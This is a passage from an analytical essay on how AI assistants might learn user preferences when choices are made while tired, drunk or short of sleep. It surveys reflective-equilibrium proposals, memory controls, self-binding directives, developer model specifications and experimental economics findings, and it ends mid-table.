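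These results support adapting help to a person's state, but they don't show that wants from every state are equally valid. Min and colleagues developed their standard for well-timed advice with mental health professionals. A user's request could make early advice acceptable, but by that standard a user in crisis would still need some help even if they asked for none.

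## The case for letting users decide which choices count

A system can overrule Ana's own judgment when it relies on a professional standard, a designer's weight for orders placed while tired, or a model's estimate of how far tiredness pushes her toward pizza. The alternative is to let Ana say which of her choices she stands by, and to learn from those. This view relies on reflective endorsement, a person's approval of a choice after informed consideration.

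### Reflective equilibrium

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Ludwig and colleagues, who want algorithms to help people reach the choices they would make on reflection. They propose this to resolve a dilemma about nudging, which is that people make mistakes but also want different things. Enrolling workers in a retirement plan by default raises saving, and in one survey over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. But the extra saving may lead a worker to take on credit card debt or give up trips to see aging parents, and no data set records how much those trips were worth to the worker.

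They write a person's error as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here X covers the person's preferences and circumstances, and D(X) is the choice they make. D*(X) is the choice they would make if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, understood it and thought it through. Deferring to revealed preference means assuming that the error, ε, is close to zero. Nudges are designed as if everybody errs in the same direction, and ordinary recommender systems are designed as if the errors average out. Ludwig and colleagues let the error vary with the person and the situation. They call the target, D*(X), reflective equilibrium, a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls.

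A choice can meet this standard and still turn out badly, because the standard depends only on what the person could have known. Software can also do part of the reflecting for the person.

The formula doesn't settle whether Ana's pizza is an error, because someone still has to decide whether her tiredness belongs in X.

The algorithm would act as a "thought partner". Before a choice, it would find options the person might have missed. During the choice, it would explain each option, add predictions and point out common fallacies. Afterward, it would help carry out the decision. For Ana, it might mention the cooked dinner in the fridge and then order whatever she picks.

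The evidence comes mostly from older programs. In the Save More Tomorrow savings program, 286 of 315 employees agreed to meet an investment consultant. Of those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% committed to saving more starting with their next pay raise, and 16% declined. In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a minor offense failed to appear in court, and a clearer form cut that rate by 7 percentage points.

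Ludwig and colleagues also show a language model rewriting the confusing summons and simplifying credit card terms. GPT-4o gave sound advice on a problem about sunk costs that 85% of students had got wrong, but no students received the advice. These demonstrations show that software can produce the explanations, but not that people choose better with them.

### How to recognize a considered choice

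Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a decision is stable, though they call the test imperfect. The developer would show a small random sample of users different suggestions and frame the choice in different ways. If a user's decision stays the same, it may be close to reflective equilibrium.

Ana's case shows one reason to let users decide. Suppose a new framing shifts her wants by 1 against whichever dish she prefers at the time. Her share of salad orders drops from 73% to 50% when she is rested, but her share of pizza orders drops only from 88% to 73% when she is tired. If we judge choices by how well they hold up under a new framing, her tired choice is the more considered one. But this test measures how strongly she wants something, and a strong want can come from any state. A stricter test could vary her state as well as the framing, but then neither dish would pass, because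 her favorite changes with her state.

If a preference is stable across a few framings, that is also weak evidence that it will be stable over a lifetime. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, imagines a seventy-year-old whose experience has led them to regret a choice that once passed the reflective test. It is unclear whether the earlier approval or the later regret should decide what was good for that person. This matters for decisions like sending a resignation letter, though hardly for choosing dinner.

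### Controls over what the assistant learns

The assistant could wait until Ana has slept and then ask whether last night's order should affect its suggestions. She could also tell it not to learn from a particular session. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, for example, creates no memories, and Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist from the profile behind its recommendations, even after they've played it. But users have to choose a Temporary Chat at the start, and someone exhausted enough to need one may not think of it.

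Memories could also expire. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, asking eight of them about particular occasions when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought up something. P4, who used chatbots partly for venting and advice, reported bad experiences with the chatbots' memory every three or four days. P4 preferred that a temporary mood not be kept, but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

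Other participants described similar problems. Two days after P1 had been in a low mood, a companion asked "are you okay?" while P1 was happily singing karaoke. P7 asked for something iced and got a reminder not to have anything cold.

The participants wanted different kinds of control. P4 wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. P1 wanted an editable store with a way to mark entries as outdated, and two others talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what the system kept. Guo and colleagues therefore separate permission to keep a memory, permission to use it in a given context, and permission to mention it openly. They don't treat their eight interviews as evidence of how common these wishes are.

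A one-week memory limit makes more sense for moods than for dinner preferences. If Ana orders five times a week, an assistant that forgets each order after seven days would estimate her pooled preference with a standard error of about 0.9, compared with 0.2 if it remembered 100 orders. It would also keep losing the evidence that she likes pizza on tired evenings.

Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into a prompt called Reconsider, which tells a model to check whether a memory is still valid, whether the user permits its use, and whether it would help now. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it or asks first. The researchers compared the prompt with brief instructions, using 80 invented scenarios and five models. No users rated the answers, but two AI judges preferred Reconsider, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. In a smaller test on two of the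 models, the researchers compared Reconsider with a version that kept the general advice on conversation but dropped the rules about memory. The judges' margins were then only 6 and 8 points, so much of the benefit may come from the general advice.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed 19 people who used a companion for 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions. Each evening the system condensed the day into a memory of up to 150 words, covering recurring concerns, the user's corrections and how earlier advice had worked out. Participants could correct the companion when they gave its understanding a low rating. Of the 37 corrections that pointed to a fault in the system, eight concerned memory. Participants also complained that the companion forgot corrections.

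Eight of the 19 said the companion recognized the kind of emotion but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." A memory of that session could easily record anger the user never felt. Quan and colleagues propose a memory that users can inspect and revise, and that shows temporary states separately from recurring preferences. P4 could then delete a recorded mood without searching through everything else. But the pizza Ana chose when tired would again fit neither group.

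### Rules for one's later self

A Ulysses arrangement is a rule that someone makes in one state to bind themselves in another. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to bind him tighter if he begs for release. Alice wanted this kind of arrangement when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food.

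Psychiatric advance directives put the idea into practice. People with a serious mental illness write them while they are well, stating which treatments they would accept or refuse in a crisis and sometimes naming a person to decide for them. Some people also want a self-binding directive, which asks clinicians to treat them even if they object during the crisis.

Self-binding can have wide support among the people it would apply to. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported having bipolar disorder. About 82% endorsed the directives, and most of those said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell.

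Trials of advance plans have had mixed results. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial with 394 people. Over a year, 27% of those offered peer workers' help with a directive were compulsorily admitted, compared with 40% of the others. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of plans that patients in England negotiated with their clinicians. Among 569 people, the rates were 18% with a plan and 20% without, a difference that chance could explain. Some clinics appear not to have carried out the planning properly.

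So a directive can work when people get help writing it and staff take it seriously. But a Ulysses arrangement needs people to be glad later that they were held to a rule they had objected to. The main outcome in both trials was compulsory admission, and fewer admissions don't show that people felt this way.

Clinicians can also assess whether a patient in crisis is able to decide, but Ana's assistant would have to judge for itself whether she is tired enough for the rule to apply. This matters less if the rule covers only learning. If Ana says on Sunday, "Don't learn from what I order after a long day," she still gets her pizza on Tuesday, and the rule restricts only the assistant. Alice's rule would deny her the food she asks for, so it needs a much stronger justification.

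A rule set in advance also reflects the user's state of mind when they set it. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed research, in a mood "where restricting myself felt like rigour". Much of the best work in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and the tool left it out for months without anything looking like an error. Illingworth reread the rule only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. An expiry date on the rule would have helped here too.

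### What developers tell their models

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks models to serve what people value and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need to understand intentions and values for situations that the instructions don't cover. An earlier post, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, explains that the company doesn't let its models pick which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

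The new Spec also addresses regret, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think, but it shouldn't act on a guess about the user's later view as if the user had already decided.

Under this passage, when the exhausted user tells the assistant to send her resignation letter, the assistant could mention that her visa depends on the job and offer to wait until morning. If she understands and still wants the letter sent, the assistant should send it. It couldn't secretly hold the letter back on the theory that she would be grateful after a night's sleep.

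An instruction for one night is also different from a standing instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec has a new subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of people's preferences. Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance as using such context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. If a tired user asks for three sentences, the model should write three, but it shouldn't conclude that she always wants short answers.

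Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider a person's immediate wishes, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Claude may voice concerns about a user's decision but should respect the user's right to make it. The constitution has no exact counterpart to the rule about the clearest signal. The closest passage concerns reliance on Claude, which is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection.

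A model would probably handle the resignation letter the same way under either document. Its response might differ for a student who said last week that she wanted to learn programming and at midnight tonight writes, "I'm exhausted, just give me the code." The constitution gives Claude a reason to consider last week's goal, perhaps by giving her the code and offering to go through it tomorrow. The Spec puts more weight on tonight's instruction, though a model following it could make the same offer.

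Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A warning about an angry email is easy to defend, but it is harder to say what the assistant should do when an exhausted user has heard the warning and tells it to stop asking. Both documents also describe intended behavior. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

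### When and how to ask

Asking Ana about every tired order would mean 40 questions for every 100 orders. In the study by Quan and colleagues, people kept answering several sets of questions a day for two weeks, but they were volunteers who could earn up to $80, and five of the original 24 withdrew. They also typed about 4% less per turn each day, or some 44% less by the last day. Part of this drop may be because they learned how much detail the companion needed. One question about a general rule would burden Ana less than 40 about single orders.

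Asking users a question can also harm them. Guo and colleagues note that asking for permission to bring up a painful memory may itself bring the memory back. They want such questions to be easy to decline and to avoid describing the memory.

Which choices users decide to count depends on how the assistant asks. Suppose Ana reviews her 35 tired pizza orders when rested. She would approve 27% of them if she considered each one, but half the time she accepts the default. About 22 of the 35 will count if the default is to keep an order, compared with about five if the default is to forget it. Even the consultant in Save More Tomorrow shaped workers' answers by limiting the suggested increase to 5% unless a worker was willing to go higher.

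The choice of which orders to question also matters. Nagaraj simulated car buyers with two AI agents, one of them biased toward a luxury car that didn't fit its own values. A general reminder to be practical did not change the biased agent's choice, but a prompt to reflect and choose again did. However, the prompt appeared only after an agent had picked the luxury car. Suppose Ana's assistant asks "Are you sure?" only after she picks pizza, and she then chooses again with the same probabilities. Her share of salad orders when rested would rise from 73% to 93% without any change in what she wants. Asking after every order would avoid this, but Ana would have to answer more questions.

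Nagaraj also warns that AI systems can flatter users or sound so authoritative that users reflect less. But people tend to value a result more, and regret it less, when they feel the decision was theirs. This is a reason to ask Ana, even if her answers are imperfect.

The most serious difficulty is that the user's answer depends on whether she is rested or tired when asked. Suppose the assistant shows her all 100 of her orders and asks which should count, and she approves each one with the probability that she would pick that dish at that moment. If she answers when rested, the approved orders give a Δu for salad of about +0.95. If she answers when tired, they give about −2.05. Both estimates come from the same 100 orders, so whoever schedules the question largely decides the result. Asking her in advance which state's answers to use doesn't help, because her reply would also depend on her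 state at the time.

Ana may find it easier to say when she wants each meal than to decide which want matters more. Whether rested or tired, she could give the same answer, that she wants pizza on tired evenings and salad otherwise. The assistant could then store the condition along with the preference. Rested people often misjudge what they will want when tired, so the assistant should compare her answer with what she actually orders.

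## Whether fatigue, sleep loss and alcohol change wants or add errors

In the example, Ana's tired orders are assumed to differ from her rested ones because she wants something else, and Ben's because he chooses less carefully. With real users, the cause has to be established, because pooling still lists the right dish first if an impaired state only adds choice noise, but can list the wrong one first if the state causes a preference shift.

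Experiments can separate random errors from a change in what people want if they measure both how consistent people's choices are within a state, such as drunkenness, and how the average choice differs between states. Researchers have done this, at least in part, for alcohol, sleep loss and fatigue, and less for hunger. Most participants were students or other young adults choosing between gambles, payments and gifts. None were using an AI assistant, so applying the results to an order history is an extrapolation.

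### Testing choices for consistency

GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, is the standard test of whether a set of choices could come from one stable ranking of options. Suppose that on Monday a slice of pizza costs $1 and a salad costs $2, and Ana spends $8 on two slices and three salads. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $8 on three slices and two salads. Her choices fail the test because on each day she could have bought the other day's food for $7.

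On each day, the other day's meal would have cost only $7. On Monday she passed up Tuesday's meal even though it would have left her a dollar for more food, so she must have preferred Monday's. On Tuesday she chose the other way, though Monday's meal would also have left her a dollar. If she prefers more food to less, no single ranking is consistent with both purchases.

More generally, buying a bundle x at prices p shows that the person likes x at least as much as any bundle y they could have afforded (p·x ≥ p·y). These comparisons can form chains. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. A set of choices violates GARP if x ranks at least as high as z, directly or through a chain, and the person bought z when x cost less. The chains make the test harder to pass as choices accumulate. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments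 that are rational and coherent* applies GARP to moral judgments and reports that someone who judges 21 scenarios can commit up to 152 violations.

Economists also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction by which they can multiply a person's budgets so that no violations remain. Someone with no violations scores 1. Ana's two purchases stop conflicting if each $8 budget counts as $7, so her index is 7/8, or 0.875.

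*The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* explains that a person who obeys GARP is pursuing a stable goal of some kind. They might still disown that goal. For example, someone who spends every cent on cigarettes whenever they are drunk, whatever the prices, would satisfy GARP perfectly but might regret the purchases in the morning.

The result also depends on which choices the researcher tests. Ana's choices could be perfectly consistent within each state, rested or tired, and still fail the test when the researcher combines them. That failure wouldn't prove she made errors, because her preferences may have shifted between states, and passing within one state doesn't rule out such a shift.

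With only two dishes, we can measure consistency by how often two orders from the same state agree. When they are tired instead of rested, the rate rises from 61% to 79% for Ana and falls from 61% to 51% for Ben. A test of consistency alone would not flag Ana's tired orders, even though her favorite dish had changed.

### Alcohol

Economists measured the blood alcohol of customers at a bar and gave them choices to make. Customers well above the legal limit for driving satisfied GARP about as often as sober ones. They also did as well as sober customers on the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both gain the same chance of the same extra prize.

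Another experiment at the bar measured willingness to take risks. Men took about the same risks however much they had drunk. Women were more cautious than men at low alcohol levels but became less cautious as the level rose, and the predicted difference between men and women disappeared at nearly twice the driving limit.

These customers chose how much to drink, so the heavy drinkers may have differed from the light drinkers before they drank anything. Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, cite another field study in which women became more cautious with more alcohol. Their own laboratory experiment avoided self-selection by assigning the drinks at random. Thirty-nine volunteers, mostly economics students, knew that their drink might contain alcohol. Some received peach juice with enough ethanol to bring their blood alcohol to about 0.8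 grams per liter, the driving limit in several countries. The others received peach juice with a little grappa on the rim of the glass, so that it smelled of alcohol. Another 38 students did the same tasks without any mention of alcohol.

Alcohol made people more impatient and reduced how much of €20 they gave to the aid agency Médecins Sans Frontières. It did not make them more willing to take risks, and if anything, women became slightly more cautious.

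The placebo group lets the researchers separate the chemical effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one is drunk. This distinction is less useful to an assistant, because someone who orders food after four beers knows they have been drinking, so the order reflects both effects.

In *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 82 people to drink either vodka and tonic or tonic with a trace of vodka. They aimed for a blood alcohol level of 0.08% in the vodka group, about the same as in the Italian experiment. Participants then made 59 choices. Alcohol had no detectable effect on math and logic, risk-taking, overconfidence or the choice of a snack. But people with more alcohol in their blood cooperated more and gave more away in games where one person decides how to divide a sum of money.

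The two experiments found opposite effects of alcohol on generosity. This may be because one measured giving to a charity and the other measured sharing in a game, but both samples were small and both teams tested many outcomes, so the difference may also be due to chance. Earlier randomized experiments on impatience also had conflicting results. Corazzini and colleagues describe one in which drinkers became more patient, one that found no effect, and one in which only the higher of two doses made people more impulsive.

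The snack finding is the closest of these to Ana's dinner, but how much it rules out depends on the sample size. An experiment with 41 people in each group, each placing one order, would almost certainly detect a change as large as Ana's, from 73% salad to 12%, but would detect a change like Ben's, from 73% to 56%, only about 37% of the time. A null result from a study of this size is therefore decent evidence against a large shift but weak evidence against a modest one. Bregu and colleagues also told everyone not to eat for three hours beforehand, so they compared hungry drinkers with hungry non-drinkers.

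*Is Cognitive Impairment Related to Violations of Rationality?* (Davis-Stober, McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) addresses wants and errors more directly. The researchers tested the same people with and without an intoxicating dose of alcohol to see whether it disrupts transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Their analysis allowed for two explanations of inconsistent choices. A person may have one stable ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake, or may have a ranking that changes from moment to moment and follow it without error.

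Changing wants and added errors can produce different patterns of choice. Someone with a fixed ranking of A-B-C who errs less than half the time will, in the long run, choose A over B, B over C and A over C most of the time. Now suppose someone makes no errors, but their ranking is A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so their usual choices form a cycle.

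Davis-Stober and colleagues concluded that alcohol has no major effect on whether people violate transitivity. For a minority of participants, alcohol changed how they perceived or chose between lotteries with similar features, which could alter parts of their ranking of the lotteries.

This suggests that moderately drunk people still choose in an orderly way. But they may not choose what they would choose sober, and whether they do may depend on what they are looking at. Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) had people play a slot machine or a lottery game and showed some of them the low odds of winning in large letters. Among those shown the odds, intoxicated people gambled less than sober people. Eye-tracking in one experiment showed that the intoxicated people paid more attention to the odds, which accounted for their caution. Among customers at a bar, those who had drunk the most also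 stopped playing soonest when the low odds were prominent.

This result makes it harder to correct for alcohol by subtracting a fixed effect. If drinking mainly makes people respond more strongly to whatever stands out, a large photo of a pizza and a large calorie count could shift the same drunk user's choices in opposite directions. A correction estimated on one version of the app would then be wrong after a redesign. Wagner and colleagues studied gambling, so applying their result to menus is a guess, but the possibility seems serious enough that an assistant should record what was on the screen along with the order.

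### Sleep loss and bad timing

In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) made some participants mildly sleepy by randomly assigning morning types and evening types to a session at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. Of the 202 participants, 115 came at a time that suited them and 87 at a time that didn't. Those 87 reported feeling sleepier than the others and had slept less the night before.

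Each person made 50 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, and a coin toss would decide which account paid out. Equal amounts in both guaranteed the same payment either way. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so a person could usually raise the average payment by putting more into the cheaper account and accepting some risk.

Sleepy people, who were tested at a bad time, chose as consistently as people tested at a good time. About 13% of each group satisfied GARP perfectly. Afriat's index was above 0.9 for 78% of the good-time group and 83% of the bad-time group, a difference well within chance.

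Participants could also make clear mistakes in this task. Suppose a participant can put 100 tokens in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mixture between those two extremes. An even split puts 33 tokens in each. Putting 20 in the first account and 40 in the second adds risk and lowers the average payment from 33 to 30. Participants made such choices about a third of the time, and sleepy participants made them no more often.

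Sleepy people did have a greater appetite for risk. Castillo and colleagues estimated each person's certainty equivalent for a gamble, the sure payment the person would find as good as the gamble. It was higher among sleepy people by 4.4% of the gamble's average payment, or 44 cents for a gamble worth $10 on average. The researchers conclude that people's preferences can change with their state while remaining rational.

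This is the best evidence in this literature for a preference shift without added noise, but the shift is small and not firmly established. Among the most consistent participants, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample. In the published version, *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, sleepy people's allocations were still more spread out after adjusting for gender, but the p-value, calculated by resampling the data, was 0.062, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

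The sleepy group's expected earnings were slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference, so taking more risk wasn't obviously a mistake either. A designer who wanted to discount these choices would have to argue that people should have been more cautious.

By the pooling formula, a system that took 40% of its data from people at a bad time of day would overvalue gambles by 0.4 × 4.4, or about 1.8 percentage points, compared with what the same people want at a good time. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but it might matter to an investment adviser that applies it to many accounts.

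Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, tested 29 people after a normal night and after a night without sleep, in random order and about a week apart. On average, sleep loss changed neither their attitude to risk nor how heavily they weighed losses against gains, even though losing a whole night's sleep ought to have a larger effect than a badly timed session.

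The sleepless night did change what information people used. When choosing between possible gains, people who had been up all night relied less on a gamble's average payoff and more on the chance of winning, which they could see at a glance as a slice of a circle. Suppose someone can have $4 for certain or take a gamble. A 25% chance of $40 is worth $10 on average, and a 75% chance of $8 is worth $6. A person who works out the averages will find the $40 gamble more attractive, while a person who looks only at the chance of winning will prefer the $8 one.

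This result fits neither Ana nor Ben. If these people had merely become careless, as Ben does, the averages and the odds should both have lost influence, but the total use of information did not fall. Their overall willingness to gamble also stayed the same, so they did not simply come to want more or less risk. Instead, they accepted different gambles than they would have after sleeping. A system that learned from their choices would infer that they cared a great deal about the chance of winning, when they may only have been trying to do less arithmetic.

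The null result on risk is less secure than you would expect from the number of participants. The researchers could not calculate a risk preference for people who never switched between the gamble and the sure payment, which left at most 22 people for the comparison on gains. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a night without sleep made people less cautious about gains and less adventurous about losses. It would be odd if a 7:30 a.m. session really changed people's appetite for risk and a sleepless night didn't. The effect in the larger study may be specific to its task, or the smaller study may have missed an effect of similar size.

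More users sleep too little for weeks than stay up all night. Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond (2025), in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*, studied this milder sleep loss in people's own homes. In one experiment, 118 people aimed for five to six hours of sleep a night for one week and eight to nine hours for another, with a week of normal sleep in between. In another, 119 people did the same tasks at 4 p.m. and 4 a.m.

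At four in the morning, people discounted later payments more steeply, so they gave up more money to be paid sooner. Those who discounted more steeply also liked high-calorie food more, whatever the hour and when short of sleep. The link between impatience and food is a correlation across people, and it held in the afternoon too, so it may reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the late hour on impatience and, through it, on food preferences. Kakoschke and colleagues also want the results repeated with real rewards.

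Earlier studies disagree about whether sleep loss makes people prefer smaller, sooner rewards. Kakoschke and colleagues list two that found this effect and four that did not. One of the four resembled their own home experiment, but it had 37 participants and four nights of short sleep, and it used hypothetical money.

### Fatigue from mental work

Ana's tiredness comes from a day's work, and the research on this kind of fatigue is confusing. For years many psychologists believed in ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that any effort uses up. In a typical experiment, people did a short, demanding task and then did worse than a control group on an unrelated test of self-control.

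Large replications have badly weakened this theory. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested about 2,100 people with the same procedure and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. A second project, published in 2021, found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat an order as suspect just because the user spent the previous ten minutes on a tax form. But the replications tested only a few minutes of effort, so they are little evidence about what eight hours of work do to Ana.

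Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, tired people out for longer. Their fatigued group watched a stream of letters for 60 to 90 minutes, pressing one button if a letter matched the one two places earlier and another if it didn't. The control group watched nature films or cartoons. Everyone chose between gambles and sure amounts before and after the task or films. The final sample had 47 fatigued people and 25 controls.

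On average, attitudes to risk, the use of information and the speed of choosing changed by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers had expected tired people to switch to easier ways of choosing, as the sleep-deprived volunteers did.

The groups differed in how closely people's later choices matched their earlier ones. Among the controls, attitudes to risky gains before and after correlated at 0.94, so people who were bolder at the start were generally still bolder at the end. Among the fatigued, the correlation was 0.56. For risky losses, it was 0.74 among the controls and 0.32 among the fatigued. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues conclude that fatigue destabilizes preferences and makes choices less consistent.

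This pattern calls for caution because the researchers noticed it only after looking at the data, and they compared ten such correlations. Five of the differences were significant at the usual threshold, but only the one for risky gains would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. That comparison involved about 14 controls and 30 fatigued people. The groups were also not fully randomized, because the researchers later recruited 32 more people for the fatigued group alone and dropped four people who did not report feeling fatigued.

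Even if the pattern is real, it has two possible explanations. Fatigue may make each person's choices erratic, as with Ben. Or it may consistently make some people bolder and others more cautious, so that the changes cancel out in the average. In the second case, an assistant that had seen a person tired before could predict their choices the next time they were tired.

Compared with the controls, the fatigued group showed no drop in how closely their choices within the second session followed the odds and the averages. More random choosing should have caused such a drop, so this result favors the idea that each person's choices shifted in their own direction. To settle the matter, researchers could tire the same people on two separate days and check whether each person's choices shifted the same way both times.

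A reward model that learns from thousands of annotators would lose little if half of them became bolder and half more cautious, since the average shift across annotators, δ, would be close to zero. A personal assistant learns from one user, so no one else's shift offsets that user's. An experiment that finds δ near zero could therefore reassure a developer who pools data from many annotators but still worry one who pools a single person's orders.

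### Hunger

Hunger may make people more predictable. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Levy and colleagues in which going without food made people's attitudes to risk less variable, whereas fatigue seemed to make them more variable. A rule that treated hunger and fatigue as the same kind of impairment would be wrong about at least one of them.

It is much better established that hunger changes which foods people want than that it adds random errors to their food choices. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, office workers leaned toward unhealthy snacks when they chose at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry, even if the snacks would be delivered a week later. Random error would have moved their choices toward an even split instead.

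Hunger also makes the effect of sleep loss harder to isolate. Kakoschke and colleagues point out that the drive to eat peaks in the evening, and that a study of more than 1,000 people linked short sleep to higher levels of the hormone ghrelin, which increases appetite. A randomized experiment with healthy men found no such increase, so the connection is unsettled. If it exists, some of Ana's apparent taste for pizza when tired is ordinary hunger, and eating earlier in the evening would change her order more than a nap would.

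### Different answers for different choices

The table lists the experiments in which researchers controlled the person's state. It leaves out the bar customers, who chose their own doses.

| State | Study | People | What the researchers did | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Corazzini and colleagues | 39 given alcohol or placebo, 38 with no mention of alcohol | Aimed for 0.8 g per liter of blood | More impatience, smaller humanitarian donations, no increase in risk-taking |
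| Alcohol | Bregu and colleagues | 82, half given alcohol | Aimed for 0.08% | More giving and cooperation, no detected effect on risk or snacks |
| Bad time of day | Castillo and colleagues | 87, compared with 115 at a good time | Sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. | Equal consistency, gambles valued 4.4 points higher |
| Night without sleep | Mullette-Gillman and colleagues | 29, each tested in both states | Kept people awake all night | No average change in attitudes to risk or loss, more reliance on the odds |
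| Short sleep, late hour | Kakoschke and colleagues | 118 for short sleep, 119 for late hour | 5–6 hours a night for a week, or tasks at 4 a.m. | Steeper discounting at 4 a.m. |
| Mental fatigue | Mullette-Gillman and colleagues | 47, compared with 25 controls | 60–90 minutes of a memory task | No average change, before-and-after correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.94 for risky gains |
| Brief mental effort | Ego-depletion replications | About 2,100 and 3,500 | A short demanding task | Effects of 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations |

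An assistant can reasonably start by pooling the choices about risk that a user makes in these states with those made when rested and sober. The average shifts are small or undetected in every state listed, and sleepy people met the same standards of consistency as alert ones. The main exception is when someone who has been drinking sees a screen that makes either the prize or the odds stand out.

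Choices between now and later need more care. Alcohol made people more impatient in one experiment, and a late hour did in another. This shift won't average out, however many such choices the assistant records. Earlier studies disagree too much to show how large a correction should be, so it would be safer for the assistant to keep late-night decisions about loans and subscriptions separate from the rest than to adjust them by a fixed amount.

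It is unclear whether drinking makes people more or less generous. A developer who adjusted drunken donations upward based on the Italian experiment would increase the error if the American one is right.

For food, the state matters as much as the type of choice. Hunger shifts what people pick. Alcohol had no detectable effect on snack choices, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The evidence on short sleep links impatience with a liking for rich food but doesn't show that lost sleep causes either. For fatigue after an ordinary working day, none of these experiments tested what tired people choose for dinner, and the best of them suggests that fatigue may shift different people's choices in different directions. Ana's push of 3 toward pizza could be typical, rare or unique to her, so an assistant has no good average to use and would have to learn it from Ana.

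## How well people judge their own wants across states

An assistant that needs to know how tiredness changes what Ana wants could ask her. It would probably ask when she is rested, and several of the views described earlier give priority to her rested judgment. That priority is easier to justify if rested people can predict what they will want when tired. Researchers have tested such predictions mainly for hunger, craving and tedious work, and have found mistakes in both directions.

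### Errors in both directions

People in a hot state mistake passing wants for lasting ones, so hungry shoppers buy more food than they will eat. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will affect them. After a huge dinner, for example, someone may say they will skip breakfast, then eat their usual breakfast the next morning. Nordgren (2007), in *Thinking about Feeling*, follows Loewenstein in attributing the second error to memory. People can remember why they were hungry, and that they had never been hungrier, but they can't bring back the sensation itself.

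A change of mind doesn't prove that someone predicted their wants wrongly, because people sometimes see the change coming. Nordgren describes how the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, an opium addict, would hire porters after a heavy night to keep him out of the opium dens. When the craving returned, he hired other porters to scare off the first ones. Coleridge must have known that he would want opium again when he hired the first porters, so at most he underestimated how far he would go to get it.

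Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the empathy gap into a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will get, s is the state they will be in when they get it, and s′ is the state they are in now. The true want is u, and the predicted want is ũ. The number α runs from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who expects to want exactly what they want now.

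The same formula applies to Δu, the difference between two wants. Ana's Δu for salad is +1 when rested and −2 when tired. If α is 0.5, then when she is rested she predicts a tired Δu of

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (+1) = −0.5

She correctly expects to prefer pizza when she is tired, but she underestimates how strongly. Under the choice rule, she would expect to order salad on 38% of tired evenings, but she actually orders it on 12%.

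| α | Rested Ana's prediction of her tired Δu | Tired Ana's prediction of her rested Δu |
|---|---|---|
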